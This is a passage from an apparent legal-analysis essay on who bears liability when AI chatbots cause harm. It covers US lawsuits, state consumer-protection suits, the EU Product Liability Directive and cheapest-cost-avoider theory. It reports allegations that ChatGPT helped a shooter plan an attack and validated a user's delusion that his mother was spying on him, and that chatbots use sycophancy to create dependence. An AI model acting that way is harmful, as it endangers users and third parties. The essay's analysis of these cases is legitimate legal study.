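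In May 2025, a federal judge dismissed part of the suit but let most of it continue, a ruling Garcia (2025) cited in testimony to the US Senate. The judge treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

That distinction resembles the one between a model's general behaviour and a single reply. A failure to check users' ages is clearly a feature of the app. Sycophancy is harder to classify, because a developer sets it through training but users encounter it only in the model's replies.

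In January 2026, Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No court decided whether the app had caused her son's death. The ruling addressed whether her allegations could go forward. It doesn't bind judges in later cases, though they may find it persuasive.

### When the user hurts someone else

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University. The widow of one victim and a woman who survived being shot have both sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped the accused gunman plan the attack.

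Askins, the survivor, makes the bolder claim about causation. In her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), she alleges that the gunman "would have been unable to carry out" the shooting without ChatGPT's help. She says it identified weapons from his pictures, explained how they worked, and told him when the student union was busy. According to CyberScoop, the widow's lawyers describe ChatGPT's unsafe condition as a substantial factor in the injuries, which is easier to prove than Askins's claim.

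OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press, as PBS reports, that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage illegal activity. This is partly a but-for argument. If the gunman would have found the same facts with a search engine, ChatGPT is in the position of Holmes when Watson was ready to shoot. But the argument doesn't address all the plaintiffs' allegations. A search engine would not have discussed the gunman's plans with him over many messages, and the survivor also alleges that OpenAI should have interrupted the conversations or reported them.

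The reporting claim depends on three things that did not happen: OpenAI's systems flagging the conversations, its reviewers calling the police, and the police stopping him. If each step had a 70% chance given the one before, the chance of all three would be 34%, so a failure to report would not be a more-likely-than-not cause of the deaths.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known what the FSU shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that would have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argued that the First Amendment protects it, which the widow was contesting in October 2026 (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

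The same conversations can also raise separate questions about the user and a victim. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI tried to halt the estate's federal suit while related cases continued in state court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused, writing that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. A jury could find that ChatGPT caused only one of the deaths. Soelberg's own fault could reduce an award only on his estate's claim, because his mother was not the user.

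### States as plaintiffs

State governments can avoid some of these problems by suing over what a company told the public. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent and used sycophancy and imitations of emotion to make users dependent.

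Consumer protection laws usually let a state seek penalties for deceptive claims without proving that the claims injured a particular person, so the states may not need to show what would have happened to any one user without ChatGPT. They still have to show that the claims were misleading. Because "safe" is a vague word, OpenAI could argue that a product with serious risks for a few users is still safe in the ordinary sense. A statement about how well a particular safeguard works would be easier to test.

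In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also asked for a temporary order, before the case ends, to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures, according to Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. The order would restrict models that nobody has used yet because of harms that people allegedly suffered with earlier ones. Bernard and Hendrix reported in October that nine state courts were set to consider many of the same claims in parallel. OpenAI could therefore win in some states and lose in others on much the same facts.

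### The EU's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lists software as a product, while American courts are still debating whether it is one. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, but a substantial update can bring them under the new rules. Claimants don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, and they can recover for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

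Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning, and the specific needs of its intended users. Under the directive's preamble, the standard is what the public at large may expect, not what a particular person may. A user with a very rare sensitivity may therefore do no better than under the American allergy rule. But a company that offers a chatbot to teenagers would have to meet teenagers' needs.

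Under the preamble, some misuse also counts as foreseeable, including the predictable behaviour of children, and warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Companies can't use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person, so terms of use like those OpenAI cites against the Raines could not exclude it by themselves.

Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Under Article 10, however, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect, the link or both once the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. This could help someone who can't examine a model's training, though the court still wouldn't know what the user would have done without the model.

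Article 13 treats the user's fault differently depending on who was hurt. If the injured person was also at fault, a court may reduce or remove the company's liability. If a third party contributed to the harm, the company still owes the victim the full amount, though it may be able to recover some of it from the third party. A user who is hurt after carelessly following a model's bad advice could therefore receive less compensation, but someone he injures by following it could claim the full amount from the company.

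Bad advice may still fall outside the directive. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, which fits a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. A claimant would reply that the defect lies in the software that produces the answers. That seems the better reading when a model repeatedly makes the same kind of dangerous mistake. No court has yet decided the point under the new directive.

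### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

Since both the model and the user are often but-for causes, causation alone can't determine who should pay. The economist Ronald Coase made a similar point in 1960 when he described harm as reciprocal, because either side could usually have prevented it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that courts and legislators put the cost on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, because that party will then have a reason to prevent it.

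Suppose 10 million people a year ask a chatbot about medicines, and its mistakes lead to 100 serious injuries that cost $1 million each. If every user paid a pharmacist $20 to check the answer, the checks would cost $200 million and prevent $100 million of harm. If the developer could prevent the same injuries by spending $5 million on better training, it would be the cheapest avoider. Blaming the injured users would fault them for skipping a precaution that costs twice as much as it saves.

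The user can sometimes prevent harm more easily than the developer. A man who knows he is allergic to penicillin can mention it in a few words. But users don't always know what to mention, as the incomplete opening messages in the trial by Bean and colleagues showed, and it may be easier for a developer to train its model to ask.

Critics object that courts rarely know what precautions cost. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff replied in 1972 that a court only needs to decide who is best placed to compare the costs and act on the answer. For most chatbot harms, that is probably the developer, which can test its model on millions of messages and change it for everyone at once. Developers are less able to find out what happens to users after a conversation ends, though liability would give them a reason to try.

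Another objection is that users may take less care if developers always pay. This is more plausible for financial harm than for harm to health, since few people would risk a stroke in the hope of damages. Reducing awards for the user's own fault also preserves some of the incentive to take care. But where the cheapest way to prevent harm requires care from both sides, it is misleading to call either one *the* cheapest avoider.

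Liability could also make developers too cautious. Suppose no training can prevent the 100 injuries, but the chatbot's advice also prevents 300 others by sending people to hospital. The developer would have to pay $100 million for the harm, and nobody would pay it the $300 million that the good advice was worth. If the developer earned only $50 million from medical questions, it would stop the chatbot from answering them, and there would be 200 more injuries a year. Courts can allow for the benefits when they decide whether a design is defective, but they could not do so under a rule that made developers pay for every injury.

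Finally, the cheapest avoider may have done nothing wrong. Parents could perhaps prevent some harms to teenagers more cheaply than anyone else, by taking away their phones. Calabresi's argument, followed strictly, would leave the cost with bereaved parents even if a developer had knowingly released a dangerous product. Most people would think that unjust, and courts consider what each side knew and did as well as what prevention would have cost.
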